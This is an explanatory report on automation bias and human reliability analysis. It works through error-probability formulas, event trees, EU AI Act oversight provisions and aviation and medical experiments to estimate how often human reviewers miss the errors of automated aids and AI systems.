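# Automation bias as a factor in the reliability of human oversight

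## Automation bias and how human reliability analysis puts numbers on error

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. Researchers first observed it in aviation and healthcare, where people had worked with automated equipment for decades before today's AI systems. Human reliability analysis is a branch of safety engineering that estimates the probability that a person will fail at a particular task. Analysts start with a typical figure and adjust it for the person's working conditions. Nuclear engineers developed many of the early methods because they had to estimate how likely an accident was, and that estimate had to account for the control-room operators.

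An AI system gives the person overseeing it an answer, often a fluent and plausible one, before that person has formed a view. This condition deserves its own adjustment in human reliability analysis, but the practical problem is to express the answer's effect as a number that a risk calculation can use.

Here, an *aid* is any automated system whose output someone sees before making a decision. A spellchecker is an aid, and so is a language model that writes a program for an engineer to approve, though the engineer is then reviewing the aid's own output. The *reviewer* is the person who has to catch an error before it does harm.

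### Omission errors and commission errors

The usual formal definition of automation bias, from the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues, is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, an article on automated advice in hiring). The definition also distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result.

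An *omission error* occurs when a person misses a problem because the aid did not point it out. For example, someone proofreads a letter, sees no red underlining, and sends it with "form" where she meant "from". A *commission error* occurs when a person follows the aid's wrong output although other available evidence contradicts it. For example, a driver passes a sign saying that a street is closed and turns into it because the navigation system directs him there.

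The sign matters to the definition because without it, the driver would have acted reasonably enough on bad information, which is not a bias. The misspelt word was likewise visible to anyone who read the letter. In both cases, the person could have caught the error from available evidence.

An error that someone makes with an aid may be one they would have made without it. The proofreader, for example, might have overlooked "form" with the spellchecker switched off. To account for this, some experimenters record each answer twice, once before the person sees the aid's output and once after. A change from a correct answer to a wrong one is called a *negative consultation*. It is fairly direct evidence that the output changed the person's mind for the worse, but the procedure also makes people commit to an answer before seeing the output, which many real reviewers never do.

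### Why people defer to an aid

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed experiments on automation bias and on complacency, meaning insufficient checking of an automated system, which researchers had mostly studied separately. Attention plays a central role in their account. Complacency appears when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. Something similar can happen to a reviewer who already has the automated aid's answer, because looking at the raw evidence (the scan, the instrument readings, the source documents) takes effort that the answer seems to make unnecessary.

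Inattention explains only part of automation bias. People also tend to think an aid's analysis is better than their own, so they discount what they see when it conflicts with the output. This explanation depends on the aid's *apparent reliability*, which is how often the reviewer believes the aid is right. The reviewer may overestimate or underestimate how often it actually is. For example, a reviewer who has seen an aid succeed fifty times in a row has learned little about a failure that occurs once in a thousand uses.

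The remaining explanation is social. A reviewer may treat the aid as a colleague who shares the responsibility, and so work less hard, as people sometimes do in groups. If so, *accountability* should make a difference, because a reviewer who expects to have to justify her decision, or how she reached it, to someone else has less reason to see the checking as the aid's job.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes more recent evidence that bears on the first two of these ideas. In a randomised experiment by Beck and colleagues, 2,784 participants worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they held favourable attitudes to AI. The effort result fits the attentional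 account, and the attitude result fits the belief in the aid's superiority. The attitude result is weaker evidence, since participants presumably held their attitudes before the experiment and may have differed in other ways too.

The explanations matter for estimating the probability of error because they point to different workplace conditions to look for. Effort depends on the workload and on how hard the evidence is to reach. Belief in the aid depends on how well it has performed in the reviewer's experience. The sense of shared responsibility depends on who will ask questions afterwards.

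### From a task to a probability

Human reliability analysis begins by defining a task specifically enough that people can count the occasions for it and tell when someone has succeeded. "Supervise the AI system" is too vague for this. "Decide whether this code change contains a security flaw, and reject it if it does" comes closer. The *human error probability* is the probability that a person fails at the defined task on one occasion. If reviewers face 1,000 flawed changes and approve 10 of them, the estimate is 10/1,000, or 0.01. The denominator excludes changes without flaws because they gave reviewers no opportunity to make this error.

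The analyst next needs a *base probability*, the human error probability before any adjustment for working conditions. It may come from records, experiments, a published table or expert judgement, and these sources are not equally good.

A *performance-shaping factor* is a condition of the work, the person or the organisation that raises or lowers the probability of error. Time pressure is one, and so are fatigue, training and the layout of a display. The analyst expresses the strength of each factor as a *multiplier*, the number by which it scales the base probability. Suppose that reviewers miss one flaw in 100 under ordinary conditions, and that automation bias makes a miss five times as likely:

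base probability × multiplier = human error probability

0.01 × 5 = 0.05

Both numbers are invented. A multiplier is above 1 if the condition makes errors more likely and below 1 if it makes them less likely. Multiplying can produce a result above 1, which isn't a valid probability. For example, a base probability of 0.3 and a multiplier of 5 would give 1.5. Some methods correct the product for this reason, and an analyst can also multiply the odds instead of the probability.

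The multiplier on a reviewer's error probability applies equally to the expected number of flawed changes that pass review. Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 code changes, 20 of which have a serious flaw. A reviewer with an error probability of 0.01 lets through 0.2 flawed changes on average, while a reviewer with an error probability of 0.05 lets through one.

This holds only if 0.05 describes the reviewer's performance on the flaws that the system actually produces. The system may fail on the same cases that people find hard, or may present a wrong answer so persuasively that the reviewer stops looking. Analysts use the term *dependence* for the degree to which one failure (here the system's) makes another (the reviewer's) more likely. An error rate measured on other, easier flaws would leave out this dependence and make the review look safer than it is.

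### Three ways to compare two error rates

The multiplier has to come from somewhere, and the natural source is an experiment that compares people who have an aid with people who do not. Researchers summarise such comparisons in different ways, and a reader who confuses them can go badly wrong. Take an invented experiment with 200 decisions:

| Condition | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
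|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Reviewer sees a wrong output from the aid | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Reviewer works without the aid | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The probability of error is 0.30 with the aid's wrong output and 0.10 without the aid. The *risk difference* is what remains after subtracting one from the other:

0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20

So the wrong output goes with 20 additional errors in every 100 decisions. The *risk ratio* is the probability of error in one condition divided by that in the other:

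0.30 / 0.10 = 3

The *odds ratio* makes the same comparison with odds. The odds of an error are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, or p/(1−p). With the aid's wrong output they are 30 to 70, and without the aid 10 to 90:

(30/70) / (10/90) ≈ 3.86

Across the 200 decisions, the error rate rose from 0.10 to 0.30, which gives a risk ratio of 3 and an odds ratio of 3.86. Errors therefore became 3 times as probable, and multiplying 0.10 by the odds ratio would wrongly predict an error rate of 0.39. The two ratios are nearly equal when errors are rare. With 3 errors in 1,000 decisions against 1 in 1,000, the risk ratio is 3 and the odds ratio is about 3.01.

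The choice of measure matters more when the analyst applies the result outside the experiment. If a real reviewer has a base probability of 0.01, compared with the participants' 0.10, adding the risk difference gives 0.21, multiplying by the risk ratio gives 0.03, and applying the odds ratio to the odds of 1 to 99 gives a probability of about 0.037. These predictions differ by up to a factor of seven because each calculation rests on a different assumption about what stays constant between the laboratory and the workplace. Analysts cannot tell from the table which assumption is right, and need evidence from tasks with different base probabilities.

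### Why the question arises for AI

Safety arguments about AI systems rely on human reviewers. In the framework *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) observe that people in many fields increasingly regard human oversight as a critical and perhaps final safeguard. They also warn that overseers can miss inaccurate outputs or fail to intervene effectively, and that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do so. They define effective oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Anyone who calls oversight effective in this sense is therefore making a claim about how often the reviewer fails, even if they give no figure.

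AI developers make claims of this kind in their own safety documents. According to Bengio and colleagues, developers' frameworks for managing severe risks commonly require, once safeguards are in place, an analysis of the remaining risk or a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Human oversight is one safeguard developers can use during deployment. Organisations often combine several safeguards because none is perfectly reliable, and it is hard to say how much human review adds without some estimate of how often it fails. Bengio and colleagues also note that these frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds. An analyst who estimates a human error probability for someone reviewing an AI system may therefore find no agreed limit to compare it with.

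European law has the same gap. Article 14 of the EU AI Act mentions automation bias by name but sets no acceptable error rate for the overseer and no method for measuring one. The article requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Under paragraph 4(b), in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026 on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must supply the system so that overseers can, as appropriate and proportionate, "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The paragraph singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for human decisions. Other parts of the article cover the overseer's ability to interpret an output, to disregard or reverse it, and to stop the system. The measures must be in proportion to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the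 context of use.

Awareness is also an odd requirement if the aim is to reduce errors, because a reviewer may know that people over-rely on such systems and still approve a wrong answer late on a busy afternoon. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis of the provision, discusses how hard the awareness requirement is to enforce and finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The criticism seems fair given the explanations above, since the organisation that uses the system largely controls workload and accountability.

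Paragraph 5 of Article 14, on remote biometric identification, is the closest the article comes to a numerical rule. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, except where this requirement is considered disproportionate under Union or national law in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum. If each person missed a false match with probability 0.05 and the two failed independently, both would miss it with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. But both start from the same system's proposed match, and to the extent that this match misleads them in the same way, the true figure is higher by an amount the law does not specify.

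None of these duties applies yet. The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU legislature changed the timetable through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", whose recitals cite delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities' conformity assessment frameworks. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, the rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education, migration and biometrics, and from 2 August 2028 to AI systems within products already covered by EU product-safety law. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) confirms the December 2027 date for stand-alone systems. The delayed standards could in principle supply the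 measurable criterion that the article lacks.

The scientific literature does not offer a single figure to replace it either. Bengio and colleagues write only that the magnitude and persistence of automation bias "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability". They cite only a 2017 systematic review by Lyell and Coiera, which was published before people began to review the work of large language models. Their statement is cautious and gives no rates, but it counts against any universal multiplier for automation bias. An analyst who takes a value from one task and interface needs to justify applying it to another.

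An organisation can also measure its own reviewers. Bengio and colleagues mention proposals for periodic tests of employees and "reliance drills", which monitor for over-reliance on AI systems. One such test uses a *planted error*, a known error that someone puts into a reviewer's work to see whether the reviewer catches it.

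## Defining the reviewer's failure and what it is compared with

A planted error measures how often a reviewer accepts something wrong. Reviewers can also fail in the opposite direction, by rejecting something right, and the probability of either failure depends on what the aid has just shown them. An *event tree*, a diagram that splits wherever events can go more than one way, keeps these cases apart. The tree in *PSA Integration*, a web page on including AI advisers in probabilistic safety assessment (the calculation of accident probabilities from the failures that lead to them), splits twice. The AI's recommendation is correct or incorrect, and the operator follows or overrides it. With invented figures for 1,000 cases, in 50 of which the aid is wrong, the four outcomes might look like this:

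| Aid's output | Reviewer | Result | Cases |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Right | Accepts | Correct decision | 931 |
| Right | Rejects | Error | 19 |
| Wrong | Accepts | Error | 15 |
| Wrong | Rejects | Correct decision | 35 |

The last row holds only if rejecting wrong output leads to a correct decision. It does when the reviewer can only approve or refuse, but a doctor who rejects a wrong diagnosis may replace it with another wrong one. Counting errors by the final decision is therefore safer than counting them by whether the reviewer accepted the output.

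### The total error probability

Let q be the aid's failure probability, here 50/1,000 or 0.05. Let h1 be the reviewer's error probability when the aid is right (19/950 = 0.02) and h2 the reviewer's error probability when it is wrong (15/50 = 0.30). Every error comes through one of these two branches, so their probabilities add up to the total:

P(error) = (1 − q)·h1 + q·h2

0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.30 = 0.034

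In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied this equation to specialists who read breast X-rays with a computer that marks suspicious features. They defined failure as not recalling a patient who has cancer. Here q is the probability that the computer marks none of the features that indicate the cancer, and h2 is the probability that the reader then fails to recall the patient. Unnecessary recalls of healthy patients need separate probabilities because the two mistakes do different harm.

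Strigini and colleagues first considered a simpler model, which could have used the plentiful data on people reading X-rays without the computer. They dropped it partly because they could not be sure that readers perform the same way with the computer. For the same reason, h1 and h2 should both come from people who have the aid. The gap between h1 and h2 is not all automation bias, because some cases are hard for both the aid and the reviewer (a form of dependence), and some errors are invisible in the evidence the reviewer has.

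Automation bias raises h2, but the same readiness to accept the aid's output tends to lower h1, because accepting right output is the correct decision. A reviewer who accepts everything has an h1 of 0 and an h2 of 1, so the total error probability is q, the same as without review.

Total error can also fall while the bias grows. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* warns of this for clinical decision support: a more accurate system may reduce errors overall and leave clinicians less able to notice the failures that remain. Suppose a better aid brings q down to 0.01, and reviewers respond by checking less, so that h2 doubles to 0.60:

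0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.60 ≈ 0.026

The total has fallen from 0.034 to 0.026, although reviewers now miss 60% of the aid's failures instead of 30%. The rate at which wrong outputs get through, q·h2, has also fallen, from 0.015 to 0.006. If q had fallen only to 0.04, q·h2 would have risen to 0.024. These errors become less frequent only if q falls by a larger factor than h2 rises.

The formula also shows when an aid is worth having at all. If h0 is the error probability of a reviewer without the aid, and h2 is greater than h1, the aid reduces total error as long as

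q < (h0 − h1) / (h2 − h1)

With an h0 of 0.05 and the original h1 and h2, the limit is about 0.11, and it falls to about 0.05 if h2 is 0.60. *PSA Integration* recommends that analysts who lack data assume pessimistic values for both the AI's reliability and the automation bias, then check whether the adviser still brings a net benefit. This inequality is a quick way to check.

The benefit depends on h1 being lower than h0, which an analyst should check. In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) showed that the X-ray aid, which earlier studies had found helpful or neutral on average, reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by some readers on others. They also pointed out that false prompts take time and attention to dismiss, so people may do worse with an aid even on cases where its advice is correct.

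### Which baseline to use

An organisation that has measured h2 among its own reviewers can use it directly in the formula. An analyst who borrows from an experiment usually needs a multiplier, and has to decide what to divide h2 by. In the invented experiment of the previous section, reviewers erred with probability 0.30 after a wrong output and 0.10 without the aid, a risk ratio of 3. Suppose another group saw right output and erred with probability 0.04. Dividing 0.30 by 0.04 gives a ratio of 7.5. Both ratios are correct, but an analyst who multiplied the unaided probability of 0.10 by 7.5 would predict an error rate of 0.75, when the experiment found 0.30.

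An unaided group is the natural baseline for measuring the effect of introducing an aid that turns out to be wrong. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support* (2012), pooled four medical experiments of this general kind. In three of them, physicians interpreted electrocardiograms with or without a computer's reading of the trace. The physicians without it also made mistakes on the same traces, and their error rate is the denominator of the ratio.

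Other experiments compare wrong advice with right advice. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues, which the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI product. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The risk ratios for error are therefore about 4 and 3. They are large partly because right suggestions presumably prevented some mistakes that readers would have made alone, which lowers the denominator. These ratios suit a base probability measured with a working aid and would probably overstate the harm if applied to one measured without an aid.

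A third option is to compare each person's judgments before and after they see the output. This removes differences between groups, but it changes the work. Strigini and colleagues thought that judging the X-ray first would better protect readers from the computer's influence, while looking at the X-ray and the output together seemed faster. They also doubted that readers would keep to the slower procedure just because they were asked to.

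*Does More Advice Help?* (2024) notes that people commonly see the AI's recommendation before recording a decision of their own, especially in data labelling. Yet in 20 of the 22 experiments reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), participants gave their own answer first. People who have already worked through a case can compare their answer with the AI's, so these experiments may well underestimate errors in workplaces where the recommendation comes first.

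### Negative consultations and error rates

Goddard's own experiment shows why the rate of negative consultations (right first answers that become wrong) does not work as h2. She asked 26 British general practitioners to prescribe for 20 fictional patients each. After every prescription they saw advice from a simulated decision-support system and could change their answer. The advice was right for 14 patients and wrong for 6.

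| First prescription | Final prescription | Cases |
|---|---|---:|
| Wrong | Wrong | 190 |
| Wrong | Right | 68 |
| Right | Wrong | 27 |
| Right | Right | 235 |

The advice did more good than harm, raising correct prescriptions from 50.4% to 58.3%. The 27 negative consultations were 5.2% of all 520 cases, but the advice was right in 364 of those cases. If the system had been less reliable, the percentage would have been higher even if the doctors had behaved the same way. Goddard makes the same point about the earlier studies she reviewed, which reported rates of 6% to 11% without stating how reliable their aids were.

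Goddard also divides the 27 by the 156 cases with wrong advice, which gives 17.3%. This is closer to what the event tree requires, but it omits the doctors who were wrong before they saw the advice and stayed wrong. Their patients would receive the wrong drug or dose too. Let b be the probability that a reviewer's first answer is wrong, s the probability that wrong output turns a right answer wrong, and c the probability that a reviewer corrects a wrong first answer in spite of wrong output. Then

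h2 = b·(1 − c) + (1 − b)·s

and the negative consultation rate is only the second term, (1 − b)·s.

The thesis does not break down the first answers by whether the advice that followed was right. But Goddard randomised which scenarios carried wrong advice, so about half of those 156 first prescriptions were probably right, as in the whole experiment. On that assumption, s is 27 out of about 79, or 34%. If no doctor corrected a wrong first prescription after wrong advice, h2 is about (77 + 27)/156, or 67%. This rough estimate is nearly four times the 17.3%. The risk ratio is only about 1.35, because the doctors' initial error rate was already about 50%.

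The system may not have caused all 27 changes. People sometimes abandon a right answer when they reconsider it, and measuring how often requires a control group that reconsiders without advice. The earlier studies of negative consultations had no such group, so Goddard left them out of her pooled analysis. She still regards negative consultations as the clearest measure of automation bias, because the percentage of wrong decisions after wrong advice includes people who were wrong to begin with. That is a good reason to use negative consultations to study influence, but a risk calculation must also include the errors people would have made anyway.

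Research on AI advice has the same difficulty with the word *over-reliance*. In what Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, a person over-relies whenever their final decision follows wrong advice, regardless of their first answer. This is close to h2. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) counts only cases in which the user's first answer differed from the AI's, and reports how often users switched to the AI's prediction when it was wrong. A formula in Raees and Papangelis's appendix divides the number of changes from a right answer to a wrong one by the number of all initial disagreements, including those in which the AI was right. Papers using these definitions could therefore report different over-reliance rates for the same behaviour.

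A more precise measure is *relative self-reliance*. Among cases where the person's first answer was right and the advice was wrong, it is the share in which the person kept their answer. The quantity s is 1 minus this share. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) explains that such measures exclude cases where the first answer and the advice agree, because nobody can tell whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgement. An analyst has to put those cases back, since a reviewer who independently makes the same mistake as the aid will approve it.

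Records of how often reviewers accept an aid's output are even less informative, because the same acceptance rate can occur with very different levels of accuracy. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right 66.7% of the time and people who follow 66.7% of its recommendations. All their decisions are correct if they override only the wrong recommendations, but accuracy drops to 33.3% if they override only right ones.

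### When the AI's own work is under review

The X-ray computer and the prescribing system help someone judge a patient who would be there anyway, but an engineer who reviews an AI system's program is judging something the AI made. In the tree, "the aid is right" therefore now means that the program is sound, and h1 is the probability of rejecting a sound program. Such rejections waste time but let nothing dangerous through, so a claim that review stops dangerous code concerns only q·h2, which accounts for 15 of the 34 errors in the table of 1,000 cases.

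It also removes the natural baseline. One substitute is reviewers' performance on the same work when it is attributed to a person. The nearest example among Goddard's four pooled studies is an experiment by Sowan in which nurses checked orders for continuous drug infusions for children, some computer-generated and some handwritten. In Goddard's analysis, the nurses made errors on 38 of 72 opportunities with the computer-generated orders and 29 of 72 with the handwritten ones, a difference that chance could explain. Print and handwriting also differ in legibility and layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the order's source.

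A cleaner experiment would give all reviewers the same flawed program and tell half of them that a colleague wrote it. Any difference in h2 would then come from their beliefs about the author. But because both groups would read the same polished code, the experiment would not measure how the polish affects reviewers, and the resulting multiplier could be too low.

The other substitute is to have the reviewer make an independent judgement before seeing the output. This is easy to arrange for a diagnosis, but for a long program it could take as much work as writing the program, and the reviewer's version might differ from the AI's without either being wrong. Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have mostly tested reliance measures on classification tasks with a fixed right answer, which generative output often lacks. A narrower question about the output can have a fixed right answer,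 such as whether a change lets one customer read another's files. If the AI system also explains why its code is safe, the reviewer can answer the question from the code alone, then read the explanation and answer again. The difference between the two answers measures how much the explanation influenced the reviewer, but not how much the code did.

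## Error rates in aviation and monitoring experiments

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick counted the errors people made on the same events in a simulated flight task, with and without an automated aid. Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) described the experiment as the first direct comparison of cockpit tasks with and without a computer's help. Skitka's final report to NASA on the wider project, *Automation*, gives the method and the counts.

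### The same events with and without an aid

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, pressed a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for readings in a red zone. A gauge went back to normal after ten seconds if the student didn't respond. Half of the students also had an automated monitor that announced events and gave instructions. The experimenters told these students that the monitor could miss events or give wrong instructions, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

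Skitka's trials contained 100 events. The automated monitor failed to announce six of them and gave a wrong directive on another six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). The risk ratio is about 13.6 and the odds ratio about 22. The statistical test for this comparison seems to cover 64 students instead of 80, and Skitka does not explain why. Her discussion also gives the aided students' accuracy on these events as 65%, but an average of 2.44 misses out of six means 59%.

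The 3% is a doubtful base probability because Skitka counted an unannounced event as missed only if the student did nothing, since even pressing the wrong button showed that the student had noticed something. For the 88 events that the monitor handled correctly, she counted only correct responses, and students without the monitor averaged 71.85, an error rate of 18%. The two sets also contained different proportions of map and gauge events, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. But if the unaided error rate for the unannounced events were near 18% under the stricter count, the risk ratio could not exceed about 5.5, because an error probability cannot be higher than 1.

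The monitor helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, against 83.68 for those who did not. The formula from the previous section shows where the remaining errors came from. The aid's failure probability q is 12/100. With the monitor, students got 83.03 of the 88 ordinary events right, so h1 is about 0.056. They made 2.44 + 3.92 = 6.36 errors on the 12 events where the monitor failed (the 3.92 are wrong directives that they followed), so h2 is 0.53:

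0.88 × 0.056 + 0.12 × 0.53 ≈ 0.113

More than half of the aided students' errors therefore came from 12% of the events.

### Following a wrong directive

The students made an average of 3.92 commission errors out of a possible six, or 65%. Results varied widely, from one student who followed none of the wrong directives to the 23% who followed all six.

No unaided rate exists for comparison, because the students without the monitor received no directives to follow. The published totals suggest that Skitka credited those students with all six of these events, which would make the denominator of a risk ratio zero. An analyst can use the 65% as a direct estimate of h2 for a similar task, but cannot convert it into a multiplier.

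Another approach is to estimate how many of the errors people would have made on their own. *Fast, Accurate, but Sometimes Too-Compelling Support* (2023) describes a visual search experiment with cues in an augmented-reality headset. When the cue was wrong, participants erred about 60% of the time with an icon and about 92% of the time with either of two cues that marked a location. The researchers attributed half of the errors with the icon, and most of those with the location cues, to blind following. They attributed the rest of the icon errors to participants' own fallible judgement. They believed that people who saw the icon examined the object more thoroughly before confirming it.

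*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports much lower rates. Participants identified aeroplanes using a printed guide and a decision aid, and they followed incorrect advice no more than 9.0% of the time in either of two samples, one from the US Military Academy and one from the general public. This figure is comparable with Skitka's 65% only if its denominator also excludes cases where the advice was correct.

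On average, Skitka's students underestimated their monitor, thinking it announced 81% of events when it announced 94%. This counts against the idea that people rely too much on an aid only because they think it fails less often than it does. However, students who thought the monitor gave more wrong directives followed fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44), which fits that idea. One passage in the report contradicts the report's own table on this point. The students also gave their estimates after the task, when those who had caught the wrong directives would remember more of them.

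Skitka attributes the errors to people failing to check the gauges, rather than reading them and disbelieving them. She bases this on scenario studies in which students who knew the exact reliability of both sources showed no overall preference for the computer.

### Crews, training and prompts to verify

Skitka tested whether a second reviewer reduces errors, using the same flight task with 144 other students, 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. Everyone had the monitor, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong directives. Across all conditions, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events (31%) and followed an average of 3.25 of the six wrong directives (54%). Pairs did no better than individuals on either error.

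If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. Adding a second person had no detectable benefit, which suggests that the two people's misses were strongly dependent. However, the design also gave the second person little chance to help, because co-pilots had to solve 75 multiplication problems while they watched the display, and only the pilot could press the buttons.

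The experimenters also varied the instructions. They told one group that it could verify the monitor's directives and a second group that it had to. A third group also had to verify every directive, and learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them.

| Instruction | Wrong directives followed, out of 6 | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Could verify | 3.84 | 64% |
| Must verify | 3.31 | 55% |
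| Must verify, with training about the errors | 2.59 | 43% |

Only the training about the errors made a reliable difference, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary instructions but having no effect on omission errors. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick report the same result in the abstract of the journal version. A plausible reason is that trained people remember to check a directive when they see one, but nothing prompts them to check when the monitor misses an event. Half of the participants also saw the word "Verify" next to each directive, and this changed neither error rate.

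NASA ran a companion experiment with professional pilots. It tested only two-person crews, so it could not show whether the second pilot helped, but Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem for these crews.

Aviation Today describes simulated flights between Los Angeles and San Francisco in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Memory may be part of the problem, since Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots flying such scenarios tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there.

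The magazine mentions a separate study in which 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews with automatic sensing equipment. If the shutdowns were mistakes, the risk ratio is 3. That is far below 13.6, but with a base rate of 25%, the ratio could not exceed 4.

### How often pilots miss unexpected events

Most simulator studies of rare events can test each pilot only once or a few times, so the error rate from any one of these studies is unreliable. *Predicting the Unpredictable* (Hooey, Wickens and colleagues, 2009) pooled 26 studies in which pilots met an event that nobody had warned them about, such as an aircraft on the runway or an invalid instruction from air traffic control. Pilots missed 32% of the events, although every event was clearly visible or otherwise detectable. This rate is total misses divided by total events, so larger studies counted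 for more.

The rate varied with the circumstances. The ratios in this table are calculated from the pooled rates:

| Comparison | Miss rates | Risk ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| First unexpected event / later ones | 0.48 / 0.29 | 1.7 |
| With / without a head-up display (flight data projected in the pilot's forward view) | 0.39 / 0.31 | 1.3 |
| With / without a "highway in the sky" (a perspective picture of the flight path) | 0.45 / 0.22 | 2.0 |
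| Faulty clearance by text only / by text and voice | 0.69 / 0.38 | 1.8 |

These ratios do not measure automation bias as such, because the displays were not necessarily wrong about anything. Hooey and colleagues suggest that the displays narrowed the pilots' attention or made them complacent. An omission error can arise in the same way, when someone attends to the aid and misses what is happening elsewhere.

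Pooling also mixes studies that differ in other respects. *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen* (Wickens, Hooey and colleagues, 2009) analysed 25 studies from largely the same collection and looked separately at truly surprising events. Pilots with a head-up display missed fewer of these events (37%) than pilots without one (48%). This reverses the overall pattern, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers suspected that the group without a head-up display did badly because several of its studies used the highway display, which draws the eyes down into the cockpit. The two papers share most of their data, so they are not independent support for the same figure.

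Wickens and colleagues collected the rates to test a model that predicts whether a pilot will notice an event. Its inputs are how conspicuous, expected and important the event is and how much effort it takes to look. The model's predictions correlated with the observed miss rates at 0.73. Such a model could help an analyst estimate error rates for an untested display.

### How much the aid does and how it fails

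An automated aid can point to a problem, diagnose it, recommend an action or carry the action out. Jamieson and Skraaning discuss a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments that compared different degrees of automation. A system counted as more automated if it took over later stages of this work or did more at a given stage. For each experiment, the analysis ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 when the two rankings agree completely and −1 when they are reversed.

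More automation was correlated with better performance while the system worked (an average correlation of 0.51 across 16 experiments) and with worse performance when it failed and people had to take over (−0.34 across nine). The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared systems that only analysed information with systems that also chose or carried out an action. In these, the correlation was 0.68 while the system worked and −0.90 when it failed, although the second figure comes from at most six experiments. An AI system that writes a program has already chosen and carried out the action, so its reviewer would be overseeing the riskier type of system.

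None of these correlations can serve as a multiplier, because ranks do not show how many more errors people made. Taking over from a system that has stopped is also a different task from noticing that its output is wrong. The analysis grouped omission and commission errors under loss of situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is going on), which had a weaker correlation of −0.29 across 11 experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the selection criteria were reasonable but doubt that it is practical to use such data to predict performance in a complex system. Their objection also applies to borrowed multipliers.

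The type of failure matters as well as its frequency. *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 68 people did a simulated drone-monitoring task with an aid that warned of collisions. Some versions of the aid tended to miss dangers, and others tended to raise false alarms. The researchers measured *compliance*, which is agreeing with the aid when it gives a warning, and *reliance*, which is agreeing with it when it is silent. *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* (Yamani, 2025), a set of slides by a co-author of the paper, illustrates the terms with a smoke detector. Leaving the building when it sounds is compliance, and staying when it is silent is reliance.

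Compliance was higher with the aid that missed dangers, and reliance was higher with the aid that raised false alarms. Earlier experiments had found a similar asymmetry, but this may have been because false alarms were easier to notice than misses. Jackson and colleagues made the two equally noticeable and still found the asymmetry. People seem to learn which kind of output to distrust. They may ignore the warnings of an aid that often raises false alarms and still trust its silence, which leaves them open to omission errors when it misses something. Compliance and reliance include agreement with correct output, so they are not error rates, but the result supports estimating separate multipliers for omission and commission errors.

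Experience with one aid can also affect how a reviewer treats another. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), participants monitored two drones, and an unreliable drone appeared to reduce their trust in and use of a perfectly reliable one. This effect would raise h1, since people would reject correct output more often.

### What limits the use of these rates elsewhere

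Aids in these experiments failed far more often than most people would tolerate at work. Skitka's monitor failed 12 times in about 67 minutes. The imperfect aids in the drone experiment were right 70% of the time, and Yamani calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high. A reviewer whose aid fails once a month has much less reason to stay alert, so her h2 could be higher than the students'. The pilots missed 48% of first unexpected events and 29% of later ones, which is consistent with this.

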